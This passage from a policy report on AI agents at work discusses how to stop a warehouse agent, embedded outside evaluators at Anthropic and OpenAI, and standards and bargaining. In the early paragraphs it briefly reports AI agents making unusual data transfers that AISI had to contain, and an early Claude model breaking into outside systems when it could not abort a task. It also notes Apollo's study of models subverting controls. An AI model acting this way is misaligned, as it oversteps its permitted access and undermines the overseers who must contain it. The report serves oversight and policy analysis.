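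For the warehouse, that could mean a lower default rate, the last roster that a manager approved, and robots parked away from walkways. Managers would also need to practise the change, which is a good test of whether they still have the skills that EU-OSHA fears automation erodes.

Stopping an agent also takes time. AISI's security team noticed the agents in July only because of unusual data transfers, and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. That is quick for a security problem, but in that hour a warehouse picker working at 350 items an hour would handle another 350 items before the rate came down.

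An agent also needs a way to stop itself. In one of Anthropic's incidents, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task. A warehouse agent that cannot meet the 6 pm deadline safely should be able to hand the problem to a manager and report that the orders will be late. It cannot do this if the only outcomes it can record are success and failure.

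### Outside evaluators and resident inspectors

An employer cannot examine the model inside its agent, so it depends on others to do so. Anthropic and OpenAI, the companies behind many agents, have begun to give outside evaluators internal access. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR would have access similar to that of employees. EconoTimes reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic compared the arrangement to resident bank examiners. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as participants.

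The nearest comparison in industrial safety is nuclear power. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed resident inspectors at power plants since the late 1970s. Federal rules require plants to give them office space and the same immediate access that regular employees have. The inspectors work for the regulator, which publishes their reports. If a company asks to keep information confidential, the regulator decides whether to withhold it.

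| | Nuclear resident inspector | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of access | Federal rules | Agreement with the company | Agreement with the company | Agreement with the company |
| Who can limit publication | The regulator | Anthropic, for set categories of sensitive information | OpenAI, for confidential information | OpenAI, for non-public information and all results on internal-only models |
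| Power to order changes | The regulator can shut the plant | None | None | None |

Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it decides whether material falls into the categories it may redact. METR's first major report under this access, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that redactions had happened, but readers cannot check most of the reasons for those conclusions. In METR's earlier report on four companies, redactions had generally not affected anything important to its conclusions.

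OpenAI's terms are narrower. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working inside OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to subvert the controls on them. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) reports that OpenAI may not redact a finding simply because it is unfavourable. However, Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo can disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

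The Transluce pilot lasts six weeks and starts in December. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says OpenAI approves the staff who take part, and the access is not comparable to an employee's. The full report will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone outside management will see the unredacted evidence.

Critics compare these terms with the promise of "employee-like access" that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who objected that assessors had narrow scopes and could not read the company's internal messages. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee OpenAI has not approved. OpenAI replied that assessors can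 ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz fairly concludes that OpenAI chose credible partners when nobody was forcing it to, but has not yet kept Altman's promise.

Evaluators' independence also depends on their financial ties. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially, and Transluce is accepting no payment from OpenAI. But Anthropic plans to use Accenture, a consultancy that helps businesses deploy AI, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Anthropic concedes there is no settled way to fund this work, and aims to propose by 15 December how governments could support it. A public levy on developers, paid to a regulator that chooses the evaluators, would come closer to the nuclear arrangement.

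Even a fully independent evaluator would not replace a labour inspector. The teams at Anthropic and OpenAI study models, training and monitoring, and will not visit a warehouse to investigate a picker's wrist pain. Their findings could, however, help an employer choose a supplier.

### Who should write the rules?

Some think existing safety law is enough, and Safe Work Australia's guidance takes this approach. Its practical advantage is that the duties apply on the day an employer installs an agent, whether or not the software counts as AI. They include training and supervising workers, and giving them a real chance to ask questions and raise concerns. The weakness is that employers must judge a system that only the supplier can fully examine, so a general duty works best where suppliers must also provide information.

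Others want rules or standards written for AI. EU-OSHA regards legislation as the first step but warns that it cannot make work safe without cooperation between companies, workers, authorities and technology firms. The main international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, was published in December 2023 and sets out how an organisation should manage its AI systems, through a policy, named responsibilities, risk assessments, assessments of the effects on people, internal audits and reviews by senior management. The organisation must repeat its assessments at planned intervals and when it plans significant changes. An outside auditor can certify that the organisation meets the standard.

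ISO/IEC 42001 would help a warehouse that does not know which agents it has or who approved them. But the certificate covers the management system, so it does not show that a particular agent sets a safe picking rate. ISO 45001, the equivalent standard for health and safety, has stronger requirements for consulting workers, letting them participate and using the hierarchy of controls, all of which matter to the pickers. An employer could use ISO/IEC 42001 to keep track of its agents and ISO 45001 to decide what to do about the hazards.

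Unions and some labour lawyers would rather settle these questions by negotiation. In Germany, for example, works councils have a legal right to a say over technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance, and since 2021 the law has treated an outside expert as necessary when a council has to assess AI. A council could insist on the 2,600-item cap before the employer deploys the agent. A negotiated rule can also suit a particular building better than a national rule.

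However, bargaining protects only workers who have someone to bargain for them, and about 6% of private-sector employees in the United States belong to a union. Negotiators can also give up a slower pace in exchange for higher pay. That kind of trade is reasonable when the issue is hours, but a poor one when workers could be injured. Bargaining is better for improving on a legal minimum than for replacing it.

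Employers' groups often object that new duties would cost more than they prevent. Governor Newsom made a version of this argument when he vetoed California's No Robo Bosses Act, and it has some merit for small firms. If an agent's supplier updates the model every month and each reassessment takes a safety adviser two days, the work takes 24 days a year, about a tenth of a full-time job. A warehouse with 80 pickers can absorb this if it prevents one or two serious injuries, but a firm with twelve staff and a rostering agent probably cannot.

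The cost depends largely on how much authority the employer gives the agent. If the twelve-person firm's agent only suggests a roster, and the owner checks it against fixed limits on hours and rest, a model update changes little and a short check is enough. If the agent can change shifts at night and message staff on its own, every update could affect someone's health. Withholding that authority ranks at the top of the hierarchy of controls and also saves the firm most of the paperwork.
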